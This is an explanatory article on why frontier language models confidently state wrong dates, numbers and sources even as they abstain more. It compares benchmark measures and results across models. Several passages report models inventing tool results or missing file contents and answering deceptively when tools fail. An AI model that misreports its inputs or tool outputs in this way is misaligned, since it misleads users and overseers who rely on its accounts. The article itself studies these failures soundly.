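# Why frontier language models still state wrong dates, numbers and sources with confidence, even as they abstain more

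## What is a hallucination, and how is it scored against abstention?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from an enormous collection of writing. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them for facts they once looked up, such as the date of a treaty, the revenue of a company or the paper that first reported a result. Sometimes a model presents a false statement as fact, without a suitable warning. This is called a hallucination, and it is hard to catch because it is usually written as fluently and confidently as a true statement.

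For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. None was right, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

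A model abstains when it declines to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. It hedges when it gives an answer but expresses doubt, for example by giving a date and warning that it may be wrong.

### Errors about the world and errors about a text

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the use of "hallucination" in language research back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models could answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world.

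The same reply can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not the other. Suppose a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge would count it as true.

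Two more of their examples are clearer. In one, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but the model writes in its summary that the company beat expectations. A reader can detect the error from the article alone. In the other, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model names Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, but nothing in the conversation shows that.

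*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier survey in calling mistakes like the Nobel example factuality errors and mistakes like the summary example faithfulness errors. In a related failure, input hallucination, a model invents the content of a file, image or tool result that is missing or contains something else. The older labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are less dependable because their definitions vary. Liu and colleagues describe the standard meaning of an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that cannot be confirmed from the source, though it may be true. Kalai and colleagues use the term for a statement that contradicts the training data or reality.

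Liu and colleagues would require testers to state in advance which document, database or state of the world counts as the reference for truth, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Readers could then tell whether two tests count the same things as hallucinations, though this wouldn't make any model more accurate.

Some people object to the word itself. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has said that it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks, and Kalai and colleagues themselves remark that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience. The disagreement over whether a hallucination must be confident matters more here, because it changes which errors are counted. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reserves the term for confident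 errors. It treats a wrong date given with an appropriate expression of doubt as "a hypothesis offered for consideration", which should not be counted as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, also defines hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true".

The narrower definition fits what users care about, since a warning gives them a reason to check. But it requires someone to judge whether a hedge was adequate, and a model that attached the same doubt to every sentence would never count as hallucinating. Yona and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that a hedge is useful only if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty about that answer.

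### Answering from memory

A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. OpenAI points out that no labels in that collection mark statements as true or false. In post-training, developers use example conversations, human ratings and automatically scored tasks to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. They often also try to reduce falsehoods.

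A closed-book question tests what the model retains after both stages, since the model must answer without a search engine or documents. Such tests are relevant even though ChatGPT searches the web by default, because many other programs call the same models without a browsing tool. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) add in *AA-Omniscience* that searching well also takes knowledge, because a model that misreads an acronym will search for the wrong thing.

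### Three outcomes, four measures

Much of the evidence on closed-book errors comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions assembled at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A typical question is which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on (the answer is KVOS-TV). A question entered the set only if two people independently arrived at the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. The test is therefore hard by design, and its error rates don't estimate how often a model errs in everyday use.

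A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but says van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, despite the hedge. SimpleQA's errors thus include some that Yona and colleagues would not call hallucinations, and the published percentages do not separate these from the rest.

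AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test by Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth grade, "partially correct". If the correct heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. Artificial Analysis also tells the model that it should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, whereas SimpleQA's standard prompt contains only the question.

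Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. The table applies four measures based on these counts to a comparison OpenAI published on 5 September 2025, between two of its smaller models on SimpleQA without web access. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, answered 22 correctly and got 26 wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1, answered 24 correctly and got 75 wrong. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so *p* is zero.

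| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | 22 ÷ 100 = 22% | 24 ÷ 100 = 24% |
| Error share of answers | *i* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
| Hallucination rate | *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 |

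Accuracy treats an abstention and an error alike, so the older model scores slightly higher on that measure. Terven and colleagues use the term "selective risk" for the share of answers that are wrong, excluding abstentions. This measure is closest to a user's position because it shows how likely an answer is to be wrong once the model has given one.

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate only over questions a model fails to answer correctly. When o4-mini failed to give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. Other publishers use different denominators, which readers need to know to interpret a reported fall in the rate. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's August 2025 report on its tests of the model and the source of the figures above, defines the SimpleQA "hallucination rate" as wrong answers out of all questions. This gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 26% instead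 of 33%. Elsewhere, the system card uses the phrase for the share of individual factual claims that contain an error. By that measure, the larger gpt-5-thinking had a rate 65% lower than its predecessor o3 on typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing switched on. On SimpleQA, its rate was only 13% lower, at 40% compared with 46% for o3.

The net score gives a point for each correct answer, takes one away for each wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *q* exceeds one half. This threshold depends on the penalty chosen for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues note that with a penalty of nine points per error, a model would have to be right on at least 90% of its attempts to avoid a negative score.

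A model that abstained on every question would also score zero. Jackson and colleagues calculate that in November 2025 such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. Scores have risen a great deal since, and the leading model reaches 67 on the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

### Fewer errors, unreliable answers

According to OpenAI's figures, the cautious model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, made about a third as many errors as the older one, 26 against 75 per 100 questions. That is a large improvement for anyone who relies on these models. But 26 of the 48 answers the cautious model gave were wrong, so an answer from it to one of these questions was slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

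Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later reran the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, abstained even more this time, on 63.2% of questions, and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. They then added a line to each question to tell the model that only fully correct answers would receive credit, so it should make its best guess. Abstentions fell to 1.5%, while correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9.

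If the model's original answers stayed much the same when it was told to guess, then roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly. But it had not abstained often enough, since 57% of the answers it gave before the instruction were wrong.

A model that abstains more often is also not necessarily more accurate when it does answer. In the original SimpleQA results of 2024, Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75.3% of questions, and about 79% of the answers it gave were wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview abstained on only 9.2%, and 53% of its answers were wrong. It had much more knowledge to draw on, and answered 42.7% of all questions correctly, compared with Haiku's 5.1%.

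The hallucination rate can mislead in the same way. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Leaving partially correct answers aside, these figures imply that about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5. GPT-5 guessed far more often when it lacked the answer, but it also gave more than twice as many correct answers, which kept the two shares close. A user who compared only the hallucination rates would wrongly expect a given answer from GPT-5 to be much less trustworthy than one from Haiku.

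Abstention therefore reduces the number of errors without necessarily making the remaining answers reliable. A user of gpt-5-thinking-mini still gets 48 answers, with nothing to show which 26 are wrong. Hedges could identify them, but only if the model's confidence differs between its right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues give the limiting case of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, meaning its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

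## How often do models of different size, price and generation answer wrongly instead of abstaining?

The best evidence on how models differ comes from AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis asks models from many developers the same questions and keeps adding new models. By October 2026 it had comparable results for 86 models. A model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more or by abstaining more, and leading developers have differed in which of the two they achieved.

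### What AA-Omniscience asks

Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The team chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages. The grading model's instructions include typical questions, such as which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case (Faulkner County), and who originally proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (Carl Ginet).

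A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then fixed or discarded the bad ones. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because a Python expert would have no reason to know the date.

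Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several leading developers and used the results to keep the test difficult. As with SimpleQA, the error rates therefore apply to hard questions, not everyday use. Little of the difficulty comes from recent events, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern information that first became public in 2025.

The instructions tell the model to give only the answer and to make clear if it needs more context or tools. At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies. Jackson and colleagues picked it because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than the other models' grades did, among the models they tried.

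The grading is strict about version numbers and similar identifiers. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of the programming library NumPy, an answer of "1.5" is marked incorrect. So some recorded errors are near misses that few users would call hallucinations.

All the questions are in English and many of the sources are American or British, so the results may not carry over to other languages. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may be phrased in a way that suits OpenAI's models.

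On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised edition, v1.1. The company removed questions that leading models almost always answered correctly, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. Most models score lower on v1.1 because the easy questions are gone, so the drop doesn't mean the models got worse, and scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable.

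The hallucination rate probably changed less than accuracy did. It covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a question that almost every model gets right barely affects it. But the new questions could have moved the rate in either direction.

The revision also dropped 600 of the original 6,000 questions, which the company had made public so that developers could test their own models. Releasing them created a risk that some developers would train on them, but Artificial Analysis found little sign of this. Across the 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones.

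### Many right answers, or very few wrong ones

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. A year later, Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning effort, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 on the revised test.

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It failed to answer 21 correctly, and its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 that it answered wrongly, was about 57%. The published scores are whole numbers, so the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%.

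Two Google models have the lowest hallucination rates in the ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, is lowest at 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon rounds to the same figure. When these models lack the right answer, they almost never give a wrong one.

Carbon must also give fewer right answers than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest of these is 64, so Carbon's net score can be at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, Carbon's net score is *A* − 0.04 × (100 − *A*), where *A* is its accuracy in percent, so *A* can be at most about 65%.

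The table shows these results alongside some from the launch. The number of wrong answers is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Edition | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 |
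| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 64% | 39 | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | v1 | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | v1.1 | at most 65% | 4% | at most 4 | at most 64 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.5 Haiku had, but it gives about half as many wrong answers because it leaves only 21 of every 100 questions without a correct answer, compared with Haiku's 84.

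A high hallucination rate doesn't show that a model judges its own knowledge badly. A model that knows exactly how likely each of its answers is to be right gets the best net score by answering whenever that chance is above one half. Suppose it is certain of 60 answers out of 100, has a 70% chance on another 30 and has no idea about the last 10. It answers 90 questions, gets 81 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 47%, because it answered 9 of the 19 questions it didn't get right.

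The poorly informed model can answer 10 questions with certainty, has a 70% chance of being right on another 10 and cannot answer the other 80. It answers 20 questions and gets 17 right and 3 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 3 out of the 83 it did not get right, or just under 4%. The other model's rate is 13 times as high, although both estimate their own chances of being right perfectly and follow the same policy. Users should still trust the other model's answers more, since 10% of them are wrong, compared with 15% for the poorly informed model.

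Fable 5.2's results look much like those of the well-informed model in this example. They don't prove that it chooses well when to answer, because a model that chooses less well could produce the same totals. But its 57% rate isn't evidence that it answers recklessly either.

Mistakes in the test also raise the hallucination rates of strong models somewhat more. Suppose one reference answer in 100 is wrong and a model gives the true answer to that question. The grader then marks the model's answer wrong. This would raise Fable 5.2's hallucination rate from 55% (11 out of 20) to 57% (12 out of 21), but Claude 4.5 Haiku's by only about 1 percentage point.

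The choice between Fable 5.2 and Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Carbon's accuracy were 60%, it would give between one and two wrong answers per 100 questions, and Fable 5.2 would give 19 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 would be the better choice if a wrong answer did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one did good. If Carbon's accuracy were 40%, that threshold would be about four times.

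The extra right answers are probably worth having for someone looking for leads to check, but someone who will copy the answer into a contract would do better with Carbon. Artificial Analysis faces the same trade-off when it combines this test with eight others in its overall Intelligence Index, and it gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations.

### More knowledge at Anthropic, more abstention at OpenAI

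Anthropic's leading models give fewer wrong answers than those of a year ago, mainly because they have more knowledge. Per 100 questions, Claude 4.1 Opus gave 36 right answers, 31 wrong ones and 33 that were abstentions or partly correct. Fable 5.2 gave 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 that were abstentions or partly correct. Its hallucination rate is no lower than that of 4.1 Opus and may well be higher. The two models were tested on different editions of the test, but most models score lower on the newer one, so the comparison probably understates how much knowledge Anthropic's models gained.

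The models in between fit the same pattern. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ranked first in accuracy and net score but 15th in avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

On the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly below that of Mythos 5 and ahead of every other Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports these results and also covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards.

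Anthropic notes that the difference in net score is within the error bars. With only 600 public questions, chance could move the score by roughly 4 to 7 points in either direction. The two models may therefore be equally good by this measure, though one is more cautious than the other.

If a model answers more questions and its net score stays level, its right and wrong answers have risen by similar amounts. If Mythos 5.1 answered 10 more questions per 100, about 5 of the additional answers would have been right and 5 wrong. That is far better than gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, where about nine in ten of the guesses it made when told to answer everything were wrong. But anyone who minds a wrong answer more than they value a right one would still be worse off.

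This applies only to questions answered from memory. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was significantly less prone than earlier models to input hallucination, such as inventing the contents of a file. A model can therefore hallucinate less about its inputs even as it becomes more likely to answer wrongly from memory instead of abstaining.

OpenAI's recent improvement came mostly from more abstention. In November 2025, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% at high effort. A later flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92% at maximum effort, so it guessed almost every time it lacked the answer. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, cut this to 51% at the same setting and raised accuracy by 4 percentage points (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). These results predate v1.1, so the 51% shouldn't be compared directly with Fable 5.2's 57%.

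By those figures, the number of wrong answers fell by an estimated half. If GPT-5.6 Sol answered 50% of the questions correctly, it answered 46% wrongly, and GPT-6 Astra would have answered 54% correctly and about 23% wrongly. The drop is similar for any accuracy for Sol between 30% and 70%.

Such a large fall seems more likely to come from a change in how readily the model answers when it is unsure than from greater general ability. The two models had the same overall score on the Intelligence Index, 61, even though that index included AA-Omniscience. Abstention also didn't rise steadily across OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, since GPT-5.6 Sol came later than GPT-5 and abstained less.

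A model that scores well overall can still be weak in some fields. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. The 600 public questions are too few to show which model is best in a particular field, because they cover 42 topics, with only about 14 questions on each.

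### Larger models know more but don't always abstain more

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training and store what the model has learned. Companies often keep this number secret, so comparisons by size mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between size and accuracy among the open-weight models they tested. The pattern may extend to closed models. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy when it launched, and it may also have been larger than its competitors. Elon Musk, who runs its developer, xAI, had said it has 3 trillion parameters.

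The hallucination rate had no similar link to size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a newer Chinese model. The Kimi models were at the top for accuracy, but Llama's hallucination rate of 51% was one of the lowest at the time. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also had a higher net score than some models of similar or larger size.

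An even smaller model in the current edition, LFM3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters and a hallucination rate of 8%, the third lowest in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Artificial Analysis classes open models of up to 4 billion parameters as "tiny". In a model of this size, a low rate is very little evidence that an answer can be trusted. If LFM3-1.7B answered 5% of the questions correctly, an 8% rate would mean between 7 and 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, and about 60% of the answers it gave would be wrong. If it answered 20% correctly, about a quarter of the answers it gave would be wrong.

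These results suggest that a developer can train a model of almost any size to abstain, but that a small model can store fewer facts. Jackson and colleagues likewise conclude that reducing hallucinations depends on more than scale. They suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which is small but has a low hallucination rate, may suit systems that pass hard questions to a search tool, which can supply the facts the model lacks.

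General ability doesn't predict how often a model will answer wrongly instead of abstaining any better than size does. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b both did well on the Intelligence Index in November 2025, when it mostly tested reasoning, coding and tool use. But both had poor net scores on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B was well behind the leading models on most tests but did better than many of them on AA-Omniscience. Companies that choose a model for its coding or reasoning scores therefore learn little about how often it will invent a fact.

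### Cheaper models can make fewer errors

In the launch results, models that cost more to run through the test tended to have higher net scores. The cost depends on the price per token (a word or part of a word) and on how many tokens a model generates, including its reasoning before answering. But Claude 4.5 Haiku had a better net score than GPT-5 at high effort and Kimi K2 Thinking, which both cost substantially more to run.

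Comparing cheap and expensive models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's current models in November 2025, had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Haiku also gave fewer wrong answers than Opus, 22 per 100 questions compared with 31.

But Haiku gave less than half as many right answers as Opus. Excluding partially correct replies, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 46% of Opus's.

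In OpenAI's SimpleQA results from August 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 26 wrong answers per 100 questions and the larger gpt-5-thinking gave 40. In both families, the smaller model made fewer errors because it attempted fewer questions.

Whether Haiku outranks GPT-5 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues mention that a future edition could deduct half a point for each error instead of a whole one. Haiku would then have scored about 5 and GPT-5 about 14, which reverses their order. GPT-5 scores higher whenever the penalty is below about 0.83 points. Claude 4.1 Opus beats both under either scoring rule, since it had almost as many right answers as GPT-5 and far fewer wrong ones.

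The highest scores remain expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives medians of $2 and $10 for comparable models. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 also generated 275 million tokens during the Intelligence Index tests, almost four times the median.

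OpenAI's large fall in hallucinations also came with a price rise. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Small models such as Haiku and LFM3-1.7B can also abstain, so abstaining doesn't require an expensive model. Customers who pay for the most expensive models mainly get more right answers, along with other abilities that AA-Omniscience doesn't test.

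### More reasoning brings small gains

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before answering. This text might help a model recall a fact or recognize that it doesn't have one. It might also lead the model to a plausible guess that it would not otherwise have made.

For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis has published results at three settings:

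| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Net score | Implied wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13 |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13 |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12 |

Going from high to maximum reasoning effort added about two right answers per 100 questions. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, and the difference between 13 and 12 could be due to rounding. The extra reasoning may therefore have turned a few abstentions into right answers.

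The three settings are all near the top of the range, so they can't show what happens when a model goes from almost no reasoning to a lot. GPT-5's results give a rough idea. At minimal effort it was among the ten most accurate models in the launch results, but Jackson and colleagues judged its answers unreliable because it hallucinated so often. At high effort its hallucination rate was still 81%, so more reasoning evidently did not make it cautious.

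In an earlier benchmark, *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that a model should not answer directly, such as those with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, much as on AA-Omniscience.

That finding is about a type of training, whereas the Fable 5.2 results compare settings of a single trained model. The questions also differ. A model can detect a false premise or a missing detail by reading the question carefully, but it can't check that way whether it remembers the county in an Arkansas court case correctly.

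Reasoning training does not inevitably do harm on questions of memory. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had hallucination rates of 4% with reasoning set to medium and high. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%. The differences between models are far larger than any effect of the effort setting on Fable 5.2, so a user who wants fewer invented facts has more to gain from choosing a different model than from turning up the effort.

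### What the test leaves out

Models tested on AA-Omniscience have no search tool and are told to reply with nothing but the answer, which leaves little room to express doubt. A developer could fairly object that people rarely use models this way, since chatbots can search the web and can give a best guess while saying they are unsure.

The objection about hedging is partly right. In one of the examples given to the grading model, a reply says that the model isn't aware who proposed the "fake barns" experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the reply is graded "not attempted". This hedge gets no penalty, whereas SimpleQA would count a reply that names two candidates as incorrect. But it gets no credit either, although a user with two names to check is better off than one with none. A model that guessed "Carl Ginet" would get a full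 point.

AA-Omniscience therefore undervalues models that make honest, useful guesses, especially in its accuracy figures. Most of the wrong answers it records are stated without any caveat, so they are closer to confident errors than those in SimpleQA.

Search makes a larger difference to everyday use. Fable 5.2 gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 gave 49, but these rates are poor estimates of what someone using a chatbot with search will see. They are better estimates for programs that call a model without search.

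But models that can search still need knowledge. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know that "MCP" normally means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other programs. It may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

A model that can choose between searching and answering from memory also has to recognize when it needs to search. If it tends to guess, it may not look up facts it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test, measures this tendency directly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, even though its instructions invited it to say that it needed more context or tools.

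## Does noticing missing data protect against wrong facts and conclusions?

Noticing missing data gives little protection against wrong facts or conclusions. To report a missing file, a model only has to compare the user's request with the material it received. This comparison can't reveal a misremembered date or a wrong conclusion drawn from complete data, because nothing is missing in either case. A model can therefore improve at one task, such as noticing missing files, while getting no better, or even worse, at another, such as recalling dates.

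### A missing file is visible, but a false memory isn't

If a user writes "summarize the attached contract" but forgets to attach it, the model can detect the mismatch from the conversation alone, because the request mentions an attachment and there is none. It can detect an empty table column or an error message from a search tool in the same way.

Suppose the user asks when a treaty was signed, and the model recalls the wrong year. The question isn't missing any information, and the model has no list of the facts it learned in training to check the year against. It generates the wrong year by the same process as a right one. A warning would have to come from some internal sign that this memory is weak.

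Developers can also test and train models more easily on missing inputs than on remembered facts. If they delete the attachments from thousands of requests, they know the model should point out the gap every time. But a model asked for a treaty's date should answer only if it has learned the date, and otherwise abstain, so the best response varies between models.

Some missing inputs are nearly as hard to detect as incorrectly recalled facts. If a spreadsheet leaves out a subsidiary, there is no blank cell to show the omission, so the model can detect it only if it has other information that the subsidiary exists. A question with a false premise also looks complete, and the model can reject it only by recalling something that contradicts the premise.

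### What models do when testers remove the inputs

*Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports a test of whether models notice missing data. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, so the right response to every question was to say that the chart was missing. Its older model o3 gave confident answers about the nonexistent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

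The improvement didn't last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results for two newer models, this time separating prompts with strict output rules from more lenient ones.

| Model | Answered despite the missing image, strict output rules | Answered despite the missing image, lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

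The August results don't separate the two kinds of prompt, so GPT-5's 9% may not be directly comparable with these figures. But the two later models can be compared with each other, and the newer one did much worse.

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer". These prompts don't allow an answer saying that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of abstaining. The format can't explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.2's rate was also 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1's on the lenient prompts.

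The strict prompts still matter in practice, because many programs require a model to return a number or date in a fixed format. When the data is missing and the format doesn't allow a value such as "missing", a model that follows the format has to invent something. The developer can fix this by allowing such a value, without changing the model.

GPT-5.2 did no worse than GPT-5.1 when a tool failed. OpenAI asked both models questions that required browsing and made every call to the browsing tool return an error. GPT-5.2 responded deceptively 9.1% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 9.4% of the time. So a new model can handle one kind of missing input far worse than its predecessor and another kind about as well.

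The missing-image test is also a poor guide to everyday use. GPT-5.2 did worse on it than GPT-5.1, but in samples of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's automated monitors flagged fewer of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive (1.6%, down from 7.7%). OpenAI's definition of deception includes invented facts and citations, false statements about what a tool returned, and final answers more confident than the model's own reasoning.

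OpenAI's newer models are supposed to be more selective about which gaps they ask about. According to the company's page *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model uses context to fill routine gaps and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. This spares users many needless questions, but the model must judge which gaps are routine. If a table gives no currency, for example, assuming US dollars may be harmless for an American retailer and badly wrong for a Canadian one.

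### More careful with inputs, less cautious about facts

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, cover both abilities. Two of the tests had 500 prompts each. In one, the tasks needed tools the model didn't have, such as a way to run code or query a database. In the other, the prompts referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the relevant part of Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of the prompts with missing tools and 93.8% of those with missing context. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, avoided it on 26.0% of the prompts with missing tools. Earlier models often wrote both a tool request and an invented result, as though a database had replied.

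The best earlier score on missing tools, 61.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, so more capable models are not always better at noticing that they lack a tool.

Mythos Preview was much less cautious on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult closed-book questions. It answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, so it answered the remaining 27% wrongly. That means it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. By contrast, it hallucinated about one time in 16 when an attachment or other context was missing.

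These rates come from tests of different difficulty, so they don't measure exactly how much better Mythos Preview is at one task than the other. But they show that the model is less cautious about dates on questions like these than a user might reasonably expect after seeing it repeatedly point out missing attachments.

The model expresses uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer more often on some closed-book questions than on others. On ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it expressed uncertainty on 55.2% of questions and answered 12.1% wrongly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to only about 18% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Perhaps the subjects are so obscure that the model can more easily detect gaps in its information.

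Mythos Preview rejected the premise in 80.0% of questions with false premises. These questions are harder than ones with missing attachments because the model has to recall the fact that makes the premise false.

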